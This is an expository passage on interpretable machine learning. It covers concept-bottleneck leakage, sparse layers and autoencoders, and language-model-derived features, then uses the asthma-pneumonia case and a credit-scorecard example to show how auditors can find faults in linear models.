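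Joint training strongly rewards such scores. With the usual loss, a score of 0.95 for a concept that is present gives a loss of −ln 0.95, or 0.051, and a score of 0.90 gives 0.105. Lowering the score for one of two equally common species raises the average concept loss by 0.027, but the species loss falls from 0.693, the value for a coin toss, to 0.007. In the joint bird model of Koh and colleagues, λ was 0.01, which would shrink the increase to 0.0003. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) describes the same effect with cats and dogs. The two animals can't be told apart by "fur" and "tail", but a network can output a slightly higher score for fur when the picture shows a cat and for tail when it shows a dog.

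Training the network without any knowledge of the outcome doesn't prevent leakage. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to recognise handwritten fours and fives, using images that contained neither. A second network then predicted whether each digit was odd or even from the first network's two scores alone. Both concepts were false for every image, so the true concept values could give no better than 50 per cent accuracy, but the scores gave 69 per cent.

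This happens because a score depends on how close an image is to the boundary between "four" and "not four", even when the image is clearly on one side, so the scores rank the other digits by how much they resemble a four. In these data, that ranking was strongly correlated (−0.72) with the main direction in which the images varied, which alone predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 86 per cent accuracy. A linear layer might have extracted less from the two scores than the second network did.

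Leakage is worse for a reader than the suppressors in the breakfast example, because the weight of 200 applies to a quantity that nobody has a name for. The weight on carbohydrates was easy to misread, but that feature did measure grams of carbohydrate.

### Measuring leakage

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as the information that the scores ("soft" concepts) add about the outcome once the 0/1 values ("hard" concepts) are known:

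leakage = H(outcome | hard concepts) − H(outcome | soft and hard concepts)

H is the remaining uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If the two bird species are equally common, the hard concept "wings" leaves one bit of uncertainty and the soft one leaves none, so the leakage is one bit.

Researchers have to estimate these quantities by training classifiers on the scores, and the estimate depends on the classifier. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) compared several classifiers on synthetic data, where they could control the leakage, and found that boosted trees gave the most reliable estimates.

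*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports, for four designs, how much more information predicted concepts carry about the outcome and about each other than their true values do. An ordinary bottleneck scored 0.052 for the outcome and 0.012 for other concepts. A concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single score, scored about twice as high on both, at 0.098 and 0.024. Each design's values come from a single training run.

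Another design in the comparison scored almost zero on both measures, but only because it predicts the outcome from the image rather than from its concepts. Its concept scores therefore don't explain its predictions. A low leakage value is reassuring only if the prediction depends on the concepts.

### The cost of 0/1 concepts

Rounding the wing scores to 1 removes the leak and makes the two species indistinguishable. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) shows this effect on artificial data whose concepts were designed to be unrelated to the outcome. Models with soft concepts still classified well, while models with hard concepts fell to about 50 per cent accuracy, as expected.

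When the concepts are relevant but incomplete, a model restricted to them loses accuracy. Mahinpei and colleagues generated three independent numbers, and the task was to predict whether at least two were positive. The model had concepts for the signs of the first two numbers only. If both signs agree, the answer is certain, and if they differ, it depends on the third number. Someone who knows just the two signs must guess in half of all cases, and the best possible AUC is 0.875. A network trained on the true signs reached exactly 0.875. A jointly trained bottleneck with soft concepts reached 0.999, because its two concept scores also contained information about the third number.

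Havasi and colleagues propose a completeness score to detect such gaps. The score is the information that the concepts provide about the outcome, divided by the information that the concepts and the raw input provide about it together. In the example with three numbers, the outcome has one bit of uncertainty and the two signs remove half of it, so the score is 0.5. Adding the third sign would raise the score to 1.

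"Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models" gives a second reason why hard concepts perform worse. Most networks predict each concept separately, so their predictions may not reflect that an animal with fur won't have scales. A linear layer can learn to correct for this from soft scores but not from hard concepts. The paper's method instead predicts the concepts one after another, with each prediction taking the earlier ones into account. When the named concepts are incomplete, it adds a side channel, a small number of unnamed yes/no features that the network learns. The user can switch these off when a prediction has to rest on named concepts alone.

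### Whether leakage can be harmless

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete and that a usable model has to allow some leakage. With 22 bird concepts, a bottleneck with little leakage identified 47.6 per cent of the birds correctly. A hybrid model, whose linear layer also received 500 unnamed activations, identified 73.3 per cent. Its concept scores were almost as accurate, with an average AUC of 0.937 compared with 0.939 for the bottleneck.

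Besides the usual losses, the hybrid needed a training penalty for wrong predictions made after the true concept values replaced the network's own scores. This penalty pushes the linear layer to use the named concepts for what they can explain and the unnamed activations for the rest. Espinosa Zarlenga then compared the weights of the hybrid and the low-leakage model. For an average species, 4.3 of the five largest weights belonged to the same concepts in both. Two low-leakage models with different random starting points shared 4.5, while a hybrid trained without the penalty shared only 2.0 with the low-leakage model.

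This is good evidence that the penalty keeps the named concepts in use, but weaker evidence that a person can understand the hybrid, because the five largest weights are a small part of a sum with 522 terms. The unnamed activations, which are anonymous features in Lipton's sense, raise accuracy by 26 percentage points, so they must decide many cases. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a model without leakage can't fully explain the outcome either if its concepts are incomplete, and that a partial explanation is still useful.

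A modeller who accepts leakage can at least keep it out of the named scores by giving the model separate, unnamed features. A display can then show two subtotals, such as +1.2 from named concepts and +3.4 from everything else, so that a reader knows the explanation covers only a small part of the score. With the leaky wing score, the display would instead attribute the whole +5 to "wings".

### Concepts labelled by software

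Training a bottleneck requires expensive annotations for every concept. Many recent versions replace the annotators with a model such as CLIP, which measures how well a picture matches a phrase. The modeller writes a list of phrases, such as "a bird with black wings", or asks a language model to write one. The picture's match with each phrase becomes a feature, or is used to train a network that produces the features. A sparse linear layer then learns to predict the outcome from these features.

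In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) checked three such labelling models against human annotations. In the table, the first number is precision, which falls when a model reports concepts that are absent, and the second is recall, which falls when it misses concepts that are present.

| Labelling model | Computer-generated shapes | Celebrity faces | Birds |
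|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

The labels for birds were good in two cases out of three. The labels for shapes were the worst, even though their concepts, such as colour and form, are the simplest. Debole and colleagues suspect that the artificial images were too unlike the photographs the models had learned from. They left out larger models because of their cost, and today's models may do better. But the results vary so much between kinds of picture that a modeller can't assume the labels are good without checking a sample by hand.

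A model can predict accurately even when its labels are poor. One model with CLIP-based concepts scored 0.96 on a combined measure of precision and recall when detecting red pill-shaped objects among the computer-generated shapes, close to the 0.99 of a bottleneck with human annotations. But it scored only 0.28 on a measure of how well each learned concept corresponds to a single true concept, while the bottleneck with human annotations scored 0.99.

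Debole and colleagues also measured leakage by ranking the concepts from least to most related to the outcome. They trained one classifier on the true values of the lowest-ranked concepts and another on their predicted values, and repeated this while adding concepts one at a time. If the predicted values of nearly irrelevant concepts classify better than the true values, they must contain information beyond the concepts themselves. When the task was to predict a person's sex from photos of celebrity faces, leakage on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.41 for a bottleneck with human annotations and 0.99 for one with labels from LLaVA.

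Some of these systems use thousands of phrases to predict more accurately. Debole and colleagues suggest that a long list lets more information through even when the phrases are irrelevant to the task. Mahinpei and colleagues had already found that this leakage grows with the number of concepts when the concepts are random divisions of the data. An increase in accuracy after adding concepts therefore doesn't prove that the new concepts are relevant.

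### Sparse layers over unnamed features

A trained image classifier ends in a linear layer, so another approach is to keep the network and make that layer readable. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, started with a network whose last layer weights 2,048 learned features for each of 1,000 kinds of object. They froze the earlier layers, standardised the features and retrained the last layer with an elastic net penalty. They tried many penalty strengths and chose the sparsest layer whose accuracy was within 5 per cent of the best. Each kind of object then used only about 20 to 30 features, and accuracy fell from 74.0 to 72.2 per cent.

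Reading only the largest weights of the original layer would not have been a substitute. The table shows each layer's accuracy with only its largest-weight features (ten for objects, five for sentiment) and with only the others.

| Task and layer | All features | Largest weights only | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, original layer | 74.0% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
| Objects, sparse layer | 72.2% | 69.8% | 10.8% |
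| Sentiment of sentences, original layer | 91.5% | 53.1% | 91.3% |
| Sentiment of sentences, sparse layer | 90.4% | 90.4% | 50.9% |

In the original sentiment classifier, the five features with the largest weights predicted sentiment little better than chance, and the classifier worked just as well without them. An explanation based on those five features would have described a part of the classifier that contributed little to its performance.

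The features in the sparse layer don't come with names. For text, Wong and colleagues showed a cloud of the words that activated a feature most. For images, they showed the parts of photographs that activated it and an artificial picture computed to activate it as strongly as possible. The reader has to work out what the examples have in common. Artificial pictures computed from ordinary networks are often hard to make out, so most of those in the paper come from networks trained to withstand small manipulations of the input, whose features tend to look more natural.

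Wong and colleagues tested whether people could use these displays. Workers on Mechanical Turk saw five features that a layer used for one kind of object, and their weights, but not the object's name. They then picked which of three photographs the model would give the highest probability. They were right 63 per cent of the time with the sparse layer and 36 per cent with the original; guessing would give 33 per cent. Five features are a sizeable share of what the sparse layer uses for one object but a tiny share of the 2,048 in the original, so the difference depends partly on how much of the model people saw, not only on how clear the features were.

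### Sparse autoencoders

Single features inside a network often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to name. A sparse autoencoder is meant to replace them with features that each respond to one thing. Its input is the activity h of one layer of another network, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. It turns h into a much longer list of feature values z₁, z₂ and so on, nearly all of them zero, and uses these to rebuild h:

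h ≈ d₀ + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Each d is a fixed list of numbers as long as h. Training reduces the difference between the two sides while keeping few features active at a time. Training involves no concepts, so the features start without names. A common way to name a feature is to give a language model the passages in which the feature is most active and have the model write a short label. Debole and colleagues describe a version for images that uses CLIP to find the names. A modeller can't decide in advance which concepts such a model will have, so a hospital that wants a feature for bone spurs may not get one.

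The alternative is to train a logistic regression directly on h, which researchers call a linear probe. Its score is b + v·h, where v is the list of weights and v·h is the sum of each weight times its number in h. Replacing h by the autoencoder's version of it gives

b + v·h ≈ (b + v·d₀) + (v·d₁)z₁ + (v·d₂)z₂ + …

Every linear probe is approximately a linear model over the autoencoder's features, with weights v·d₁, v·d₂ and so on. Rewriting a probe this way makes it more readable only if a few terms account for most of the score. If hundreds of features each contribute a little, the reader still has a long sum to interpret, although its terms are now labelled.

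The two classifiers can still differ in accuracy. A probe can use parts of h that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, which no labelled feature covers. A classifier trained on z can make some distinctions that a probe can't, because z isn't a linear function of h. Neither is necessarily more accurate, so researchers compare them task by task, as in the sparse-probing experiments of *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). A modeller who wants readable features can train a probe as a check. If the probe is clearly more accurate, the features leave out something that the network represents.

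### Answers from a language model

A modeller can get a feature by asking a language model for it. In *CHiLL* (McInerney and van de Meent, 2023), experts wrote questions about patients, and a language model answered them from the patients' health records. A linear classifier then used the answers to predict outcomes such as whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days. It performed about as well as linear models with reference features, and its weights agreed with what clinicians would expect.

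The question gives each feature a clear name from the start, and a doctor can check an answer by reading the same note. But the answers contain errors, which change the weights. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 patients have heart failure. Of these 200, 30 per cent return within 30 days, compared with 10 per cent of the others. The language model correctly answers "yes" for 160 of the 200, and wrongly answers "yes" for 80 of the other 800. The effect on the feature's weight depends on who those 80 patients are.

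| | True diagnosis | The 80 are like other patients without heart failure | The 80 are severely ill, and 40% return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 100% | 88% | 88% |
| Patients with "yes" who return | 30.0% | 23.3% | 33.3% |
| Patients with "no" who return | 10.0% | 11.1% | 7.9% |
| Weight of "heart failure" | 1.35 | 0.90 | 1.76 |

If the errors are unrelated to the outcome, they make the groups look more alike and shrink the weight. In the last column, the model tends to answer "yes" when a note describes a very sick patient, whatever the illness. The feature then measures severity as well as heart failure, so its weight is too large. Both weights are positive, as a clinician would expect, so a reader who checks only whether the weights make sense would accept either one.

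The last column shows leakage through plain yes/no values, so hard concepts do not always prevent it. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes/no concepts can reveal a good deal about the data, and *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) also warns that irrelevant hard concepts can leak information.

A doctor can detect this kind of leak by checking a sample of notes and comparing error rates between patients who returned and patients who didn't. In the middle column, the model wrongly answers "yes" for 10 per cent of the patients without heart failure in both groups. In the last column, it does so for 40 per cent of those who returned and 7 per cent of those who didn't. This difference can't be seen in the overall accuracy, which is 88 per cent.

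### Testing a name

For features without annotations, a reader can begin by testing whether a feature's strongest examples have something in common. In 2009, Chang and colleagues introduced intruder tests for topic models, which sort the words of a collection of texts into groups that tend to occur together. People see a few of the strongest words from one group and a word from elsewhere, and try to pick out the intruder. This is easy with "loan, interest, mortgage, deposit, giraffe". The same test works for a neural feature, with passages or photographs in place of words. Success doesn't show that a particular label describes what the examples have in common.

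A stricter test of a label is whether a person or a language model can use it to predict which new examples activate the feature. The result depends heavily on how the examples are chosen, as *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* found for automatic ratings. Suppose that a feature is active in 1,000 customer messages and that the 20 that activate it most strongly are all threats to sue, so a language model labels it "legal threats". If only 300 of the 1,000 messages are threats and the other 700 just mention a deadline, the label fits all 20 examples the language model was given but is wrong for 70 per cent of the messages in which the feature contributes to the score. A fair test therefore also needs weakly active examples and messages that fit the label but leave the feature inactive. A figure for how many labels are accurate means little without a description of how they were tested.

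A user can also test a concept bottleneck by replacing a concept's score with its true value and checking whether the prediction improves. The leaky bird classifier fails this test. Correcting "wings: 0.90" to 1 raises the score from −5 to +15, and the classifier assigns the bird to the wrong species with near certainty. In Koh and colleagues' x-ray task, correcting two of the ten findings usually reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. But in a joint model that put too little emphasis on concepts, inserting the true values made the predictions slightly worse.

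Even real concepts can be hard to edit. In the joint bird model, the linear layer received log-odds. A definite "yes" has infinite log-odds, so Koh and colleagues replaced it with the 95th percentile of the training scores. Feeding the layer probabilities made edits work better, but raised the error before any editing from 19.9 to 22.4 per cent.

A model can pass the editing test even if its own scores don't accurately measure the concepts they are named after. Espinosa Zarlenga trained a network without penalising it for wrong concepts. During training, the true values of 22 concepts replaced the activity of 22 neurons, and the network learned to predict species from these values. Edits then improved its predictions, although the neurons' own activity matched the concepts only moderately well, with an average AUC of 0.81. The test therefore shows that later layers respond sensibly to an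 inserted true value, but not that a score of 0.9 produced by the network itself has the same meaning.

To check whether a score measures the concept it is named for, a tester has to look at how the score depends on the raw input. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, 2021) used explanation methods to find which parts of the input influenced each concept, and found that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. A tester can also change the input. Editing the wings out of a photograph, for example, should lower the wing score and leave the beak score the same.

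Wong and colleagues ran a check of this kind on a classifier of toxic comments. Its developers had trained it not to treat words for religions and other identities as signs of toxicity. The word clouds suggested that such words now counted as evidence against toxicity, so the researchers added the word "christianity" to three toxic comments. The toxicity scores fell from 0.52 to 0.49, 0.52 to 0.48 and 0.51 to 0.45. The changes were small and all three comments started just above the threshold of 0.5, but the scores moved in the direction the word clouds had suggested.

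## Whether people find faults by reading a linear model

Researchers suspected a fault from the word clouds in the toxic-comment study and confirmed it by editing a few comments. A better-known fault of this kind turned up in the 1990s, when researchers in Pittsburgh tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die. They hoped hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home, where care is cheaper and usually more comfortable.

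### Asthma and pneumonia

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 adults from 78 American hospitals. The records held 46 variables per patient, such as age, blood pressure and whether the patient had asthma. About 11 per cent of the patients died. Each model selected the patients it rated most likely to survive, and the researchers counted how many of those had died. The models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other, whether they selected 10 per cent of patients or 60 per cent.

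Caruana, who worked on the project, later described a problem that these error rates did not show. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that a method for learning if-then rules produced the rule that pneumonia patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model that used this pattern to decide who could go home would have sent home patients whose lower risk depended on hospital care.

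The logistic regression had learned the same thing, but the team could correct it by changing one weight. They assumed the neural network had learned it too. They could have repaired the network, for example by retraining it without the asthma feature, but they could not tell what else needed repair. If pregnant women also received unusually aggressive treatment, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. So the team chose logistic regression for use with patients, although the network was more accurate.

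The rule itself doesn't appear in the published record of the 1990s, either in Cooper and colleagues' paper or in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995), which describes the rule learner. The story so far depends on Caruana's later account. But Caruana and colleagues also trained a new model on the same 14,199 patients, a GAM with some joint effects of two features, and asthma again lowered the predicted risk. The explanation had to come from people who knew the hospitals, because none of the 46 variables describes treatment.

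Treatment can reverse the sign of a weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 11 per cent of patients without asthma die, with or without intensive care. Of patients with asthma, 20 per cent die without intensive care and 5 per cent die with it, and 90 per cent receive it. Then 6.5 per cent of patients with asthma die, and a logistic regression with asthma as its only feature gives it a weight of −0.58. If nobody received intensive care, the weight would be +0.70.

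Testing the model on new patients from the same hospitals would not reveal this, because those patients would get the same treatment. The researchers knew about the general risk. Ambrosino and colleagues warned that a model trained only on hospital patients really predicts death in hospital, and Cooper and colleagues stated that they had to assume patients at very low risk in hospital would also be at very low risk at home. They learned from the asthma rule that this assumption was false for patients with asthma.

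### What made the fault visible

The feature had a plain name, doctors had a firm expectation about it, and the sign of its weight contradicted that expectation. The same cause can produce a fault that nobody notices. Suppose that 30 per cent of patients with heart failure die without intensive care and 15 per cent die with it, and that 90 per cent receive it. The weight on heart failure is then +0.47, but it would be +1.24 if none of them received intensive care. The model badly underestimates the danger of sending these patients home, but the sign is what a doctor would expect.

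Readers can also miss an implausible sign. In the 2015 model, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care. The team in the 1990s, whose rule-based models had between 90 and 427 rules each, had not recognised either problem.

The fault would have been harder to see if the modellers had first replaced the features with principal components. Take three yes/no features and two components with invented proportions:

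first component = 0.4 × asthma + 0.6 × chronic lung disease + 0.7 × wheezing

second component = 0.9 × asthma − 0.2 × chronic lung disease − 0.34 × wheezing

If the model gives the first component a weight of +0.3 and the second a weight of −0.8, a doctor has no reason to object, since nobody expects the second component to have a particular sign. Asthma's proportions in the two components are 0.4 and 0.9, so its weight is 0.3 × 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.9 = −0.60. Anyone who has the proportions can calculate this, but only if they think to do so.

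Correlated features can hide the fault even when every feature has a plain name. If the records also contained inhaler prescriptions, earlier asthma attacks and visits to a lung specialist, the model might give asthma and these three features weights of about −0.15 each, which look too small to worry about. Or it might give asthma +0.2 and inhalers −0.8. The weight on asthma would then look right, and deleting the asthma feature would not fix the fault because most patients with asthma use inhalers.

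There is a way to find the fault however the weights divide it. Training a logistic regression without a penalty stops when no small change to a weight would reduce the loss. For the weight of feature j, this means that

Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ) × xᵢⱼ = 0

where the sum is over all training cases, pᵢ is the predicted probability for case i, yᵢ is 1 if the patient died and 0 otherwise, and xᵢⱼ is the feature's value. For a yes/no feature, only the patients who have it count, so their predicted probabilities must add up to the number of them who died. If 65 of 1,000 patients with asthma died, their average predicted risk is exactly 6.5 per cent, whatever other features the model contains. A doctor who sees this average next to the 11 per cent for everyone else can spot the problem without reading any weights. The equation no longer holds exactly if the asthma feature is left out, but inhalers and similar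 features will keep the average close to 6.5 per cent.

After people find such a fault, they still have to decide what the weight should be. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), which presents a tool for editing GAMs by hand, resets asthma so that it neither raises nor lowers the predicted risk. It calls this edit conservative, since one could argue that asthma should raise the risk. In the invented example, a weight of zero is better than −0.58 but still well below +0.70. People can't determine the right weight from hospital data alone.

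A curve can also expose faults in the data that a single weight would hide. The pneumonia database stored a zero both for normal measurements and for ones missing from the medical record. The GAM's curve for heart rate was strangely flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute, which led Caruana and colleagues to discover that no patient had a recorded value in that range and that 91 per cent had a heart rate of zero. An ordinary logistic regression would have given heart rate one weight, probably positive because very fast heart rates are dangerous, and a doctor would have had no reason to question it.

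### Planted faults and data scientists

The pneumonia team included doctors who knew what to expect of asthma. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested whether data scientists could find faults in a model by looking at charts of it. They interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, then built these problems into a data set on American incomes in 1994. The model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

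Eleven data scientists at a large technology company explored the data and the model, and answered questions about them. Six saw a GAM with its curves, and the other five saw SHAP charts of a boosted decision tree model. The counts below combine both groups.

| Problem | How the researchers included it | Participants who noticed, out of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | For 10 per cent of high earners, they changed the age to 38, the average | 4 |
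| Duplicate categories | They gave federal employees three different labels | 1 |
| Redundant features | They included education twice, in different forms | 3 |
| Arbitrary bins | They divided weekly working hours at 30, 60 and 90 | 3 |
| Outdated data | They asked whether the model would work today | 10 |
| Too few examples | They asked how to improve the model based on 20 errors | 8 |

The last two questions nearly revealed the problem. The first four problems were in the features, and participants noticed them in only 11 of 44 opportunities, even though any expression of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing. Participants were still confident that they understood the charts, with an average rating of 5.6 out of 7. One participant who saw the GAM's spike at age 38 wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

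Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience in machine learning, using the same data and models. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared most important. This made people less confident that the model was reasonable, but not significantly less willing to deploy it. Across all groups, about two-thirds rated the model as ready for deployment. Only 2 per cent could accurately describe what the score on a single feature's chart meant.

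The survey gives some support to additive models. People read the GAM's charts more accurately than the SHAP charts, and when the names were scrambled, those with the GAM were more sceptical of the model than those with SHAP. On average, people who had used machine learning for longer also read the charts better and were less willing to deploy the model. But one participant with two months of experience worried about the spike in the late thirties, while another with four years saw no red flags in scrambled charts.

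These participants were not experts on incomes, and most didn't know the data set. A labour economist might have questioned the spike immediately. The researchers also didn't tell participants about the planted faults. The results are therefore a better guide to what people notice in routine work than to what a determined auditor could find.

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) found in *It's Just Not That Simple* that, in public policy settings, people could understand black-box models about as well as interpretable ones. One possible reason they give is that more information about a model may confuse people and make them do worse on tasks with measurable answers. In the apartment-price experiments, too, showing people the model's weights made them correct large errors less. Finding a model's faults is a different task from understanding it, but people probably can't find the faults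 well without understanding the model.

### Credit scorecards and reasons for refusal

Lenders routinely check simple models of this kind. A credit scorecard assigns points to each bin of a feature, usually with more points for lower risk. For example, it might give 40 points for no late payments, 30 for one, 20 for two and 5 for three or more. A checker can read down the list to see whether the points fall as late payments rise. If "three or more" earned 25 points, more than "two", the mistake would be obvious. Such a mistake could occur because few past borrowers had that many late payments.

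Lenders also use scorecards to give reasons for a refusal. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires an American lender that refuses an application to give the applicant specific reasons, or to say that they can ask for them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, doesn't let the lender say only that the applicant's score was too low. Its official commentary requires the reasons to be factors that the lender scored. It adds that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and that the lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

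The commentary accepts several ways of choosing the reasons. One compares the applicant's points on each feature with the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. Another uses the average for all applicants. The choice can matter, as it does for our loan applicant if the lender uses this invented scorecard with a pass mark of 60:

| Feature | Applicant's value | Applicant's points | Average just above the pass mark | Average of all applicants |
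|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 2 | 20 | 29 | 31 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 0.5 | 15 | 20 | 24 |
| Years in current job | 2 | 10 | 14 | 22 |
| Total | | 45 | 63 | 77 |

Compared with people who barely passed, the applicant falls short by 9 points on late payments, 5 on debt and 4 on time in the job. A letter giving the two largest reasons would list late payments and debt. Compared with everyone, the shortfalls are 11, 9 and 12, so the letter would list time in the job and late payments instead. Both letters are accurate, but they would lead the applicant to try different things.

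An engineered feature can serve as a reason. The sample form in Regulation B includes "excessive obligations in relation to income", which describes a ratio, as well as length of employment and delinquent credit obligations, so all three of the lender's features have a counterpart on the form. If a model uses the logarithm of income, the letter can name income. A principal component is harder to give as a reason, since "component 1" would hardly count as specific. The lender could split the component into its inputs and name the ones that raised the applicant's risk.

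The requirement is more about giving accurate reasons than helping applicants understand them. In the commentary's example, a lender must disclose the age of a car if it was a main reason for refusal, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. An applicant who reads "late payments" and has never paid late can find an error in the feature. But applicants can't tell from a letter that names "length of employment" whether the scorecard gives it too much weight.

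### An audit of the lender's model

Since casual reading misses so much, an auditor needs a procedure. The following steps use the lender's three-feature model.

| Step | Faults it can reveal | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute features from the records | Programming errors, wrong units, missing values stored as zero | A correct count of the wrong thing |
| Compare signs with expectations | Weights that treatment or selection has reversed | Distorted weights with the expected sign |
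| Refit with features added and removed | Effects spread over overlapping features | Patterns that every version of the model shares |
| Score unusual cases | Weights that go wrong at extreme values | Errors in ordinary cases |
| Look for missing features | Recorded facts that the model doesn't use | Facts that nobody recorded |

The auditor starts with the payment records and counts the late instalments by hand. A small sample can miss errors. If the program gets 2 per cent of borrowers wrong, a random sample of 50 has a 36 per cent chance of containing no errors, and a sample of 150 still has a 5 per cent chance. Concentrating on suspicious values is more efficient. For example, a zero for late payments may mean that the borrower paid on time or that the database has no payment history for them, just as a zero in the pneumonia data could mean a normal or a missing measurement.

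Next, before seeing the weights, loan officers write down the sign and strength they expect for each feature's effect. They do this first because people are good at explaining whatever they are shown. One participant in Kaur and colleagues' survey approved of a model in which widowed people were more likely to have high incomes, reasoning that they inherit assets. An unexpected sign shows the auditor where to investigate, but it doesn't prove there is a fault, since the feature may be correcting for another one, as breakfast does in the diabetes model.

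Suppose the lender adds a yes/no feature for self-employment and it gets a weight of −0.4, although the loan officers expected a positive one. The lender's data include only people who received a loan. If officers had approved self-employed applicants only when they had large savings, those borrowers would default less often than others, much as intensive care made asthma look protective. The auditor can refit the model with savings added. If the weight on self-employment changes to +0.3, savings probably explain the negative sign. The auditor should also compare the average predicted risk of self-employed borrowers before and after removing a feature, because the effect may be spread over several weights.

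Unusual cases test what the weights imply far from the average. Take an applicant with eight late payments, debts of three times their yearly income and 40 years in the same job:

score = −3.0 + 0.8 × 8 + 2.0 × 3 − 0.5 × 40 = −10.6

The predicted probability of default is absurdly low, about 1 in 40,000. A weight of −0.5 per year looks harmless when most people have been in their jobs for a few years, but over 40 years it outweighs everything else. The lender could fix this by counting at most ten years or by dividing the years into ranges. The auditor needs some idea of where to look, and the weights help with that, as they did for the researchers who designed the apartment with three bathrooms.

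The last step is to look for what the model leaves out, and reading the weights doesn't help with this. The lender's model has no feature for the size of the loan, so an applicant gets the same score whether they ask for €1,000 or €100,000. An auditor can ask loan officers what they would want to know about an applicant and compare their answers with the list of features. If the lender has recorded loan sizes, the auditor can then check whether borrowers with similar scores default more often on large loans than on small ones. In the child-welfare project, some screeners also lost trust in a score because the model had missed a key fact.

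A reader can follow all five steps and still miss some faults. Suppose the officers had judged self-employed applicants by unrecorded impressions from interviews, and this had reduced the weight on self-employment from +1.0 to +0.3. The feature would match the records, and its weight would still have the expected sign. Refitting would not expose the fault, because no recorded feature captures the officers' impressions. The model would predict well for new borrowers chosen in the same way and would fail only when the lender used it to replace the interviews.

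Finding such a fault requires outcomes for people who weren't treated as they usually would be, and these are hard to get in medicine. Cooper and colleagues considered randomly assigning pneumonia patients to hospital or home, but rejected this as unethical. They suggested instead giving the model to randomly chosen doctors and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of patients whose doctors didn't have it. A lender can get such outcomes more easily, by approving a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse and seeing how many repay.
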